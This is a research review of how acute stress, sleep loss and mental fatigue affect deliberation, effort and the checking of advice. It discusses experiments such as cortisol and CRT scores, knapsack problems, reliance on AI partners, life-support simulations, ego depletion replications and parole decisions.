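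The men who had taken cortisol scored lower. The reported statistics imply a *d* of about 0.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.94, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Yohimbine made no difference to scores, although it made the men feel more stressed, which cortisol did not.

Cortisol led the men to give more of the tempting wrong answers but about the same number of other wrong answers. Bilancini and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a 30-second deadline, which mainly added unusual mistakes. If both results are right, cortisol makes people less likely to question their first thought, while a deadline leaves them confused or unable to finish. However, Margittai and colleagues' test of the change in mistakes treated 219 answers as independent, although each man gave up to three of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

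A drug experiment is also an imperfect guide to real stress. The men took 20 milligrams of cortisol. According to Shields and colleagues, even 10 milligrams raises cortisol levels four to five times as much as a stressful event does. The experiment excluded women because the menstrual cycle and oral contraceptives affect cortisol.

The finding needs repeating in a larger group, because a similar one is now in doubt. Researchers had reported that testosterone also lowers men's CRT scores, but *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study in which a single dose did not make men abandon deliberate reasoning. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) tested the effects of cortisol and noradrenaline on a different kind of decision, dividing money with others, and found that neither made choices less consistent. That doesn't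 contradict the CRT result, since people can choose consistently without much thought.

Cortisol might reduce deliberation by weakening the doubt that prompts it. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports that hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, made people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones but did not make their answers less accurate.

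### Avoiding effort

Stress may also make people less willing to think hard, even when they are able to. In *Acute Psychosocial Stress Increases Cognitive-Effort Avoidance*, Bogdanov and colleagues (2021) let 40 people choose between an easier and a harder version of a task, once under stress and once on a control day. According to McGill University, the easier version mostly repeated the same rule, while the harder one often switched between two rules, and people discovered this difference as they went along. Most preferred the easier version, and the preference was stronger under stress.

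Choices between tasks show people's willingness to make an effort more directly than test scores do, although people may also avoid a task because they expect to do it badly. In terms of the expected value of control, stress could have made effort more unpleasant or success seem less likely.

*Acute stress promotes effort mobilization for safety-related goals* reviews the few relevant experiments and finds no general change in people's willingness to make an effort under stress. In one, stressed people were less willing to make a physical effort to earn money for somebody else but just as willing to do so for themselves. As the title indicates, people may work harder under stress when the goal is safety. A stressed nurse might therefore put more effort into checking a dose than into checking a form.

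Stress may also make rewards less motivating. In *The effect of acute stress on mental effort allocation across motivational contexts*, a conference poster, 22 people went through a painful cold-water test and 23 went through a mild version, then all did a demanding task for varying amounts of money. Larger rewards generally made people respond faster, but less so after stress. If that result holds up, offering a bonus is a poorer test of whether stressed people are already doing their best.

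### Packing a knapsack

Doroc and colleagues wanted a task with right answers, so that they could separate bad decisions from unusual preferences. They chose the knapsack problem. You are given several items, each with a weight and a value, and must decide whether some combination of them is worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. In one problem, the limit was 80 kg and the target was $158.

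| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 21 | 9 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 7 | 30 | 46 |
| Value ($) | 18 | 49 | 14 | 7 | 33 | 37 | 47 | 19 |

The answer is yes, because A, B, C, F and G together weigh 75 kg and are worth $165. No other selection reaches the target. The difficulty depends on how close the target is to the best total anyone could achieve:

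difficulty gap = |target − best total| ÷ value of all items.

Here the gap is 7 ÷ 224, or about 3%, which makes the problem hard. With a target of $142, the gap would be about 10% and the problem would count as easy, because three different selections would work.

Forty-two people, mostly university students, each came for a stress session and a control session, four days apart on average, and worked on 72 problems in each. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the correct answer was yes for half of them. People had up to 40 seconds to think about each problem and earned 70 Australian cents for each right answer. They couldn't move or mark anything on the screen, so they had to keep the running totals in their heads.

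The main analysis covers the 27 people with a clear cortisol response. They solved 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. Doroc and colleagues added up how far each person's cortisol rose over a session. A rise one standard deviation larger was associated with accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1), or about one more mistake in 72 problems. The researchers controlled when people gave the speech but not how strongly their cortisol responded, so part of this association may come from whatever makes some people react more than others.

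Doroc and colleagues expected stress to impair performance more on hard problems than on easy ones, but among the 27 responders it impaired both about equally. When they analyzed all 41 people with usable cortisol data, higher cortisol predicted lower accuracy only on hard problems, but this pattern disappeared when they used two other measures of stress. The sample and the effect are too small to establish whether the impairment depends on difficulty.

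Stressed people didn't give up early. Those with a larger rise in cortisol were slightly more likely to use the full 40 seconds on a problem, and they took about as long as usual on the other problems. They were also working for money. This suggests they had more trouble solving the problems rather than less interest in trying, though time on a problem is only a rough sign of effort.

Doroc and colleagues found the largest losses in an analysis they had not planned, which looked separately at problems on which people had used all their time. On those problems, the same rise in cortisol went with a drop of 4.5 points, compared with 0.7 on the rest. In the stress session, accuracy on problems whose correct answer was yes fell from 82% when people finished in time to 57% when they didn't, which is close to guessing.

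The reason seems to be that stressed people were more likely to answer "no" when they ran out of time. "No" is a natural guess if you haven't found a selection that works, and it is right for half of the problems. Eye-movement recordings also suggested that stressed people looked at more items and spent less time on each, but only the difference in the number of items held up in the fuller analysis.

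This does not show that deadlines and stress multiply each other's effects, because everyone had the same time limit on every problem, and people ran out of time on the problems they found difficult. To test the combination, an experimenter would have to assign short and long limits at random to both stressed and unstressed people.

### Stress and two AI partners

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) used the Trier test to study how people respond to advice from an AI. Its 80 participants came from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and 75 were on active military duty. About half took the stressful version of the test and the rest the mild one. Everyone then spent 100 rounds predicting the next number in a repeating pattern of 1s, 2s and 3s. In each round they made a prediction, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer.

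Participants worked with two AI partners in alternating blocks of ten rounds. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but McGuire and Bernkopf told participants that both were right about 90% of the time. This let the researchers test whether stressed people were slower to notice that one partner was worse than promised, a question they had set out in an earlier paper, *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*. Everyone earned 40 cents for each right answer, but only half of the participants knew this while they were working.

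McGuire and Bernkopf counted how often people switched to an AI partner's answer when it disagreed with their own. People switched more often for the better of the two AI partners. Stress did not reliably change how often people switched overall or how accurate they thought each partner was, but stressed people said they trusted both partners more.

Stress had an effect only when McGuire and Bernkopf analyzed the 63 men separately. Among men who knew about the money, stress made no difference. Among men who didn't, those under stress followed the better partner less often than the others (a *d* of 0.81). Following the better partner was usually right, so the stressed men were rejecting good advice more often. But this comparison involves only 31 men, and McGuire and Bernkopf reported results for men alone only where they differed from the results for everyone. They also had too few women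 to compare the sexes directly, and the pandemic kept them from recruiting as many people as they wanted.

They also found that stressed people who knew about the money took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it. The researchers interpreted the delay as a sign of deliberation. It may be, but final decisions took little more than a second on average, which is too short for the kind of reasoning a CRT problem requires. Participants took the CRT just after the Trier test, but the paper doesn't report their scores, which could have shown whether ordinary stress has the effect that Margittai and colleagues found with a drug.

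The experiment measured whether people followed advice, which they could check only against their own sense of the pattern. Stress might matter more when checking means opening a long document and holding its details in mind, because that takes working memory, which stress reduces, and effort, which stressed people sometimes avoid.

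## Sleep loss and time of day

Researchers distinguish total sleep deprivation, such as a doctor being awake for 24 hours by the end of a night shift, from sleep restriction, such as a new parent getting five hours a night for weeks. People can also be sleepy without having lost any sleep, because the body clock makes them less alert in the early hours of the morning than in the late afternoon. Experiments often combine sleep loss with this time-of-day effect. Someone tested at 6 a.m. after a night awake has been up too long and is also at a low point of the daily cycle, and researchers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

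### Why attention suffers more than reasoning

The usual test of attention is a monotonous task in which a signal appears at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds and the person presses a button as fast as possible. A response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, Lim and Dinges (2010) combined 70 papers on people who had stayed awake for roughly one or two days, with a total of 1,533 participants. Negative numbers mean worse performance, as in the table on stress.

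| What the tests measured | Effect of sleep loss (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | −0.776 | −0.96 to −0.60 |
| Working memory, accuracy | −0.555 | −0.74 to −0.37 |
| Complex attention, accuracy | −0.479 | −0.64 to −0.32 |
| Short-term memory, recall | −0.383 | −0.65 to −0.12 |
| Processing speed, accuracy | −0.245 | −0.50 to 0.01 |
| Reasoning, accuracy | −0.125 | −0.27 to 0.02 |

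(The paper also gives a slightly different figure for lapses, −0.762.) The effect on lapses is large, while the effect on reasoning is small and could be zero. This seems odd at first, because reasoning needs both attention and working memory.

One explanation is that a lapse in attention does less damage to reasoning. If your mind goes blank for two seconds during a reaction test, you fail that trial, but you can return to a logic puzzle after a lapse. Lim and Dinges recorded only accuracy for reasoning, so their figure wouldn't show that you finished later. Puzzles are also more interesting than waiting for a signal. Lim and Dinges describe a theory from June Pilcher and colleagues that sleep loss harms dull tasks most, because people have to force themselves to keep paying attention.

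The evidence on reasoning is also thin, with 12 results ranging from a very large impairment (−1.23) to a slight improvement (0.20). The reasoning category includes vocabulary tests, which depend on knowledge that people retain when tired. An effect of −0.27, the lower end of the interval, would be larger than the average effect of acute stress on working memory.

These tests mostly measure capacity, because an experimenter gives people a problem and tells them to solve it. They provide little evidence about whether a tired person would start to deliberate without being told to. Tests of decision-making might have provided more, but Lim and Dinges left them out because they differed too much to combine.

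*Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* (Holding, Ingre and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment than most in the review. The researchers randomly assigned 182 people to stay awake all night or sleep normally, then gave them two-minute tests on their phones in the morning, at midday and in the afternoon. Those who had stayed awake did worse on attention, arithmetic and memory, but not on the Stroop task. Sleep loss made reaction times more erratic, most of all at 4:30 p.m., when the sleepless group had been awake for about 33 hours. People normally perform well in the afternoon, so the extra hours awake apparently outweighed any help from the body clock.

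### Deciding on less information

*Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (Salfi, Lauriola and colleagues, 2020) studied how much information people collect before committing to an answer, which is closer to checking. Students saw two mosaics of 100 tiles each. In the easiest version, one had 70 red tiles and 30 blue, and the other had the reverse. The computer then hid both mosaics and let the students draw tiles from one of them. They started with 400 points and lost 20 for each tile they drew. If they correctly named the mosaic, they kept the remaining points.

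In one experiment, 32 students did this after a normal night and after a night awake. Staying awake had no reliable overall effect on the number of tiles they drew. In the other experiment, 42 students did it after five normal nights and after five nights of at most five hours' sleep. They drew an average of 5.53 tiles after the normal nights and 5.04 after the short ones, a small but statistically reliable drop.

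Salfi and colleagues conclude that several short nights do more harm than one night awake, although students felt much sleepier after the night awake. But they tested the two kinds of sleep loss on different people, and the effect was significant only in the larger group, so it may be the same size in both. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review in which 16 of 25 studies linked sleep loss to worse decisions, also suggests that short nights may be worse, but one of the two comparisons it relies on appears to be the one by Salfi and colleagues.

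In both experiments, students who drew many tiles when rested drew fewer after losing sleep, while those who drew few did not change reliably. Salfi and colleagues take this as a sign that sleep loss mainly affects careful people. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since anyone who draws unusually many tiles once will probably draw fewer the next time, however well they sleep.

This task measures engagement, since drawing a tile takes no skill. But drawing fewer tiles wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the students were probably drawing too many even when rested. In the easiest version, someone who decides after one tile is right 70% of the time and keeps 380 points, for an average of 266 (assuming a wrong answer earns nothing). Someone who always draws five tiles and goes with the majority is right 84% of the time but keeps only 300 points, for an average of 251.

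Sleep loss may also change which information people rely on when they make choices. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports that after a night awake, people choosing between possible gains relied less on the information needed to find the best option and more on the information needed to find a good enough one. They took no less time and used no less information overall.

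### Falling back on a rule of thumb

Dickinson and McElroy (2017), in *Bayesian versus Heuristic-Based Choice under Sleep Restriction and Suboptimal Times of Day*, used a game in which the simple rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" sometimes gives the wrong answer.

In a version with made-up numbers, a hidden coin flip selects one of two rows, each with a left box and a right box. In the top row, the left box holds 4 black balls and 2 white, and the right box holds 6 black. In the bottom row, the left box holds 2 black and 4 white, and the right box holds 6 white. The computer draws a ball from one side, shows it to you and puts it back. You then choose a side for a second draw from the same row, and win if that ball is black.

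Suppose the first ball comes from the left and is black. This makes the top row twice as likely as the bottom one, so the right box now has a 2/3 chance of giving you a black ball. The left box has a chance of (2/3 × 4/6) + (1/3 × 2/6) = 5/9, so switching is better, but under the rule you would stay on the left. If the first ball comes from the right, you know for certain which row you are in, and the rule gives the correct answer.

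The researchers had 119 people play 40 rounds after a week of five to six hours' sleep a night and again after a week of eight to nine hours. In the 20 rounds where the rule gave the wrong answer, people averaged about 13 correct choices. Short sleep reduced that number by about one and made people follow the rule more often. It had no reliable effect on accuracy when the rule was right.

Dickinson and McElroy also randomly assigned people to play in the early morning or late evening, which suited some of them and not others. Those who played at a time that didn't suit them felt sleepier, but they did not do reliably worse in the difficult rounds. Different people played at each time, so the experiment was less likely to detect an effect of time of day than an effect of short sleep.

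It isn't clear whether the extra mistakes came from less engagement or less capacity. People who fall back on a rule should answer faster, but participants took slightly longer after short sleep. The average choice still took less than a second, so few people can have been working through the probabilities each time.

Dickinson and McElroy describe two earlier studies, one of people kept awake overnight and one of people who chose to sleep little. In both, sleepy participants gave new evidence less weight relative to what they had already been told, but neither study found that this made them less accurate. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports that two nights of restricted sleep did not alter another well-known bias, the tendency to gamble differently depending on whether the options are described as gains or losses.

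### Less willing to work

Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Deprivation Alters Effort Discounting but not Delay Discounting of Monetary Rewards*, measured engagement more directly. They offered people $20 for typing a certain number of words backward, or a smaller sum for typing nothing. They varied the smaller sum to find the amount at which each person valued the two offers equally. After a night awake, people gave up more money to avoid the typing.

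They would not have had to do the typing straight away, so they weren't simply refusing a task that felt too hard that morning. They had not become more impatient in general either, since in three experiments sleep loss did not change how much money people would give up to be paid sooner. The main weakness is that only 14 people completed the typing part of the study. They also made their choices at about 6 a.m. after the night awake and about 8 a.m. after a normal night, so the body clock may have contributed.

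A later experiment by Jurgelis and colleagues separated people's willingness to make a mental effort from their ability to do the task. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) describes how sleep-restricted people in that experiment became less willing to make the effort for a reward, even though they performed about equally well at each level of difficulty. In terms of the expected value of control, sleep loss seems to have raised the cost of effort without lowering the chance of success.

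### Failing to use feedback

In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Paul Whitney and colleagues tested whether sleep-deprived people can change their minds when circumstances change. According to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, 26 adults lived in a laboratory, and 13 of them stayed awake for 62 hours. The adults saw numbers one at a time and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. Some numbers earned pretend money and others lost it, and participants had to learn which were which by trial and error.

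Both groups began to learn. Then the researchers secretly reversed the rule, so the winning numbers became losing ones. Rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers. After 40 numbers, the sleepless group was still getting almost none right.

Ferguson describes this as a failure of capacity that effort could not overcome. That may be true, but nobody tested whether offering more money would help, and the money in the task was imaginary. According to Lim, Bennett and Drummond, the sleep-deprived group also had weaker skin responses to wins and losses. They might have been unable to take in the outcomes, or they might have stopped caring about them. A follow-up found the same weak responses after 30.5 hours awake, using a version of the task that demanded less of working memory, so overloaded working memory is probably not the whole explanation.

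Milder sleep loss has smaller effects. Lim and colleagues had 36 adults spend seven nights with five hours in bed and seven with nine. They then chose repeatedly between two islands. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds occasionally swapped without warning. After the short nights, people chose the better island about as often as before, but a statistical model of their choices indicated that wins influenced them more and that they chose more randomly.

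In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in 37 male students who stayed awake for 36 hours. The students still learned from good outcomes but made less use of bad ones. If the same happens when people use a chatbot, a tired user might remember the answers that worked and learn too little from those that didn't.

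A short sleep may not fully reverse the effects of sleep loss. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then gave them three hours in bed. The next morning, people still responded too early and failed to hold back wrong responses more often than before the sleepless night. On the most complex task, they also still accumulated evidence for a decision more slowly. Their performance returned to normal after another night with eight hours in bed.

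### Checking an automated aid at 4 a.m.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that sleepy people were less inclined to accept what an automated aid told them. This is unexpected if sleepy people collect less information, avoid effort and fall back on simple rules.

Thirty-two engineering students trained to supervise a simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits. When something broke, an alarm went off and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Before the experiment, the students practiced for four hours and passed a skills test on another day.

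Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half had the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, an automated aid diagnosed every fault. For half of the students, it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

The students could test a diagnosis by looking at tank levels, valve flows and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each student checked. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis.

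| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the needed readings viewed | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the first wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The extra three seconds are weak evidence of care, because sleepy people are slower at most things. The share of readings viewed is better evidence, since slowness alone wouldn't make anyone open more of them. Checking also appears to explain who caught the error. Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, the nine who caught it had viewed all of the readings they needed, while the seven who followed it had viewed 61.5% of them on average and had checked less and less as the session went on.

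### What the extra care cost

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their results with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey proposed in 1997. In this model, tired or stressed people protect the goals that matter most to them and neglect less important ones. They can do this by working harder, moving attention away from minor tasks, or finding an easier way to do the main one. A tired driver might turn off the radio and stop talking to concentrate on the road.

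The students' results fit this description. With the aid's help, they identified nearly every fault correctly at night, as they did by day, but they rated the work at night as more effortful. They also had to click an icon whenever it appeared, to confirm a radio link, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on.

While it was available, the aid that carried out repairs protected tired students better than the aid that only diagnosed faults. But in the last block, when students had no aid, those who had used the repairing aid took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults did not show this extra difficulty.

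The model is less useful for predicting whether tired people will check more or less. In earlier experiments by Hockey and others, sleep-deprived operators looked at fewer readings, which can be explained in the model as a way to save effort. Reichenbach and colleagues expected their students to save effort too, by trusting the aid. The students checked more instead, but this also fits the model, as protection of the main goal. To predict which will happen, researchers would have to establish beforehand whether people regard checking as part of the goal or as effort they can save.

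### How far to trust the result

The most striking finding, 7 errors against 1, comes from two groups of 16 people each. If sleepiness had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (exact test, *p* ≈ 0.04). If one more daytime student had caught the error, *p* would have been about 0.08. The increase in readings viewed is better supported, because it compares each of the 32 students with themselves, but it was only five percentage points.

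The conditions also favored checking. The researchers told students that the aid could be wrong and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. An alarm sounded for every fault, and the students knew which readings to check and could open each one with a click. They had only about six faults to deal with in 40 minutes, and Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that checking may have helped them stay awake. A tired person with 50 chatbot answers to get through would be busier, and so would have less need to check answers to stay awake.

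*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a later study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, used the same simulation. It was funded by NASA, which wants to know how astronauts will cope when automation fails. To isolate the effect of the body clock, the researchers tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without keeping anyone up all night, although the 5 a.m. group had probably slept less than usual.

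The early group again looked at the system more often. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, they also went through more diagnostic steps than when it was right, while the afternoon group did no more than usual. But the two groups did not differ reliably in the share of correct repairs they ordered at that point, which averaged 17%, compared with 89% when the aid was right. The early group also did not bring the oxygen or nitrogen back to a safe level any sooner.

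The NASA study therefore supports the finding that sleepy people check more, but not that they catch more errors. Training may explain the difference. Clegg and colleagues' participants learned the simulation from a 30 to 40 minute slide presentation and had one five-minute practice. They may have opened the right readings without knowing how to interpret them, in which case they were more engaged but lacked the capacity to catch the errors. They were also less tired than Reichenbach's students. Clegg and colleagues cite a review in which sleep loss did about three times as much damage during the body's night as during its day, so testing people at a bad hour without sleep loss may be a fairly mild test.

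In both experiments, an alarm told people when to check, but a chatbot's errors come without one. In a separate set of tasks, Clegg and colleagues had people watch for a red light while steering, listening to radio messages and managing fuel. People noticed the light 85% of the time in the afternoon and 64% of the time at 5 a.m., and the drop occurred only when the steering was difficult.

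## Mental fatigue and depleted willpower

Hours of mental work can cause mental fatigue, even in people who slept well. Psychologists use the term for feeling worn out and unwilling to make more mental effort. Sleepiness is a pressure to fall asleep. People can be sleepy without having done any work, as on a night flight, or mentally exhausted but still awake at night, as a chess player may be after a five-hour game. Boredom also makes people want to stop, but a bored person may gladly take on a harder task if it is more interesting, while a mentally fatigued person would rather not. Someone can be in all three states at once, for example after a day spent on tax returns.

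According to the theory of "ego depletion", self-control draws on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Self-control here includes resisting temptation, overriding habits and persisting with difficult work. Rejecting the intuitive answer "10 cents" and working out a better one would presumably draw on the same store. If so, people who spent the morning being polite to rude customers would be worse at checking a chatbot's answers in the afternoon.

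### The evidence for a limited store

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory in 1998. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and resist a plate of chocolates gave up on unsolvable puzzles much sooner than students who could eat the chocolates. In another of their tasks, people crossed out every "e" on a page until it became a habit, then had to follow complicated rules about which ones to leave. Hundreds of later experiments used the same design, in which one group does a demanding task, another does an easy version, and everyone then does a second task that requires self-control.

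In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.67), according to *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*. An effect of that size would mean that the average person who had done the easy task outperformed 73% of those who had done the hard one. But journals had probably published the successful experiments and not the failures. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a reanalysis of the same data that corrected for this bias and found no effect meaningfully different from zero. Another team, using a different selection of studies, still found an effect of 0.24 after correcting. Because such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, settling the dispute required new data.

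### Two large replications

Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). In the first task, which took seven and a half minutes, people pressed a button whenever a word contained an "e". The depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was next to a vowel or one letter away from one. In the second task, people identified a number while ignoring distracting ones. The groups did about equally well on the second task.

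Defenders of the theory objected to the replication's first task. Dang (2016) pointed out in a commentary that Baumeister's participants had first formed a habit of crossing out every "e", and had worked from text that was hard to read. Hagger's version kept only the complicated rules, so it may not have demanded much self-control.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), the next replication, is harder to criticize on these grounds. Kathleen Vohs, who led it, has defended the theory in print with Baumeister, and experts in depletion research proposed the tasks. Twenty laboratories restored the habit-forming stage of the crossing-out task and then timed how long people kept trying to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. At the other 16, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion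 group could not use any word containing an "a" or an "n". All participants there then made estimates, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

| Evidence | Size | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | 198 tests | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| 2016 replication | 2,141 people | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| 2021 replication | 3,531 people | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The researchers excluded about 30% of the participants from the 2021 estimate under rules they had set in advance (for example, for making too many errors or using their phones). With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still tiny.

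The watermelon questions are the closest of these tasks to deliberation, because people have to reason their way to an answer they don't know. The effect on those questions was 0.01. The depletion group gave up on the figures 27 seconds earlier, though, out of nearly 17 minutes. Everyone had to stop after 20 minutes, and many people probably reached that limit, which could have hidden part of a larger difference.

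These results rule out an effect as large as the one the 2010 meta-analysis described, at least for tasks like these, but not a very small one. A third multi-laboratory project found a *d* of 0.10, which would take more than 3,000 people to detect reliably, according to *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*. Typical experiments had only a few dozen people.

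The replications also provide little evidence about people who are really tired. In the 2021 project, the depleting first tasks felt much harder than the easy versions but caused little fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the depletion group rated their fatigue at 3.29 and the others at 2.89. Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue. But people gave these ratings after the second task, so some may have felt tired because it had gone badly.

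Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the replication project does not show whether ego depletion exists. That seems too generous to the theory, because its supporters had spent two decades reporting sizable effects from tasks this short, and the replications contradict those reports.

### Longer and harder tasks

*Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review defending the theory, describes the effect's replicability as well established and recommends longer and stronger first tasks. The evidence from longer and harder tasks is mixed.

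In Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, people did the Stroop task for an hour. For one group, the word and the color of the print conflicted three-quarters of the time, and for the other they always matched. Before and after, everyone pressed a left or right key according to the color of a circle, which takes slightly longer when the circle appears on the side opposite the correct key. In the first study, with 82 people, this delay grew from 17 to 25 milliseconds after the hard version and fell from 24 to 20 after the easy one. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but more than half of it came from the gap between the groups before the Stroop task. A second study, in which 52 people did both versions, found no effect.

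Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, ran four preregistered studies with 686 people. After a task they found extremely effortful, people were no worse at suppressing the habit of reading the word in the Stroop task, but they settled for less evidence before answering. Lin and colleagues conclude that people lose interest in making further effort. A tired reader might likewise accept a chatbot's answer after a quicker look, even if their ability to spot mistakes hasn't declined.

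Even this loss of interest doesn't always appear. In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025) gave 172 people a draining or an easy first task, then offered some of them a reward for the next one. They measured effort by changes in blood pressure. Rewards made people try harder, but the first task affected neither their effort nor their performance.

The theory has also changed. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) accept that the early version, in which the brain runs out of fuel, needed updating, and the 2024 review emphasizes conserving energy over exhausting it. The newer version is more plausible, but it is close to the rival view that people stop because continuing no longer seems worth the effort. If people who are conserving willpower will still use it when the reward is large enough, both theories predict much the same behavior.

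### A day of hard tasks

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, had people work for six and a quarter hours on two tasks in which a letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's color told people whether to sort it by vowel or consonant or by upper or lower case. In the other, they said whether it matched an earlier letter. For 24 people, who did a harder version, the sorting rule changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and the earlier letter was three places back. For the other 16, the rule changed once and the letter was one place back. Both groups spent the same time in the same laboratory, so time alone can't explain any difference between them. It is harder to separate the effects of hard work from those of relaxation in an experiment like Mullette-Gillman, Leong and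 Kurnianingsih (2015), *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, whose control group watched relaxing videos.

Throughout the day, people also chose between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback was a wait for the money, half an hour of hard mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. Wiehler and colleagues had adjusted the sums so that everyone began the day choosing each option about half the time.

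As the day went on, people with the hard tasks, unlike those with the easy ones, increasingly took the smaller sum to avoid waiting or making an effort. Neither group became less willing to take risks, so the hard tasks didn't simply make people pick the safest-looking option. The reluctance to work also can't be just a distaste for more of the same letters, because it extended to cycling and waiting. People took as long as ever to choose, but their pupils widened less as they did, which suggests they put less effort into deciding.

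Their performance held up much better. Both groups got more than 80% of the letters right all day, and accuracy didn't fall detectably faster in the hard group. Feelings of fatigue also rose about equally in both groups, so asking people how tired they were would not have revealed the effect on their choices.

Wiehler and colleagues suspect that hard thinking becomes harder to sustain because glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, builds up in the front of the brain and may become harmful. At the end of the day, people who had done hard tasks had more glutamate in a frontal region involved in control than people who had done easy ones, while a region that handles vision showed no difference. The researchers had expected glutamate to rise in the hard group, but instead it mostly fell in the easy group. A measure of how freely glutamate and a related chemical move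 through the tissue did rise with hard work. People in whom this measure rose more also shifted their choices more (a correlation of .43). The correlation with the amount of glutamate was .30 and could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that these associations don't prove that glutamate limits thinking. The finding that people's choices changed would stand even if this explanation were wrong.

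### Unable or unwilling

Most of the evidence suggests that long mental work reduces people's willingness to make an effort more than their capacity to think. Wiehler's participants kept getting the letter tasks right, which earned them money, while turning down optional work. Wiehler and colleagues also cite earlier findings that higher pay tends to improve performance even in exhausted people, which couldn't happen if they had no capacity left.

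People's willingness to make an effort can also change from minute to minute. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* reports that two kinds of fatigue, only one of which went away with rest, made people choose rest over working for a reward. Both kinds mattered most when the work was hard and the reward was small.

But motivation may not fully make up for fatigue. Wiehler and colleagues mention that after four or five hours, professional chess players start making mistakes they would not make when fresh, even though they have strong reasons to concentrate. Time pressure may cause some of these mistakes, but even a very large prize probably could not always restore a tired mind completely.

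### Parole hearings

"Decision fatigue" is the idea that making one decision after another makes later decisions worse, or at least pushes people toward easy options. The most famous evidence is Shai Danziger and colleagues' 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end, but the rate jumped back up after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on the safe choice of leaving prisoners where they were.

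This interpretation requires strong and weak cases to come up in roughly random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Suppose a judge grants parole to 40% of prisoners with lawyers and 10% of those without, whatever the hour. Her rate will fall from 40% to 10% before lunch and return to 40% when the next prison's cases begin, even if she never gets tired.

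Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. That answers part of the objection, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Andreas Glöckner later raised another scheduling problem. Favorable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end most sessions with quick refusals. He showed in a simulation that this could produce a good part of the decline.

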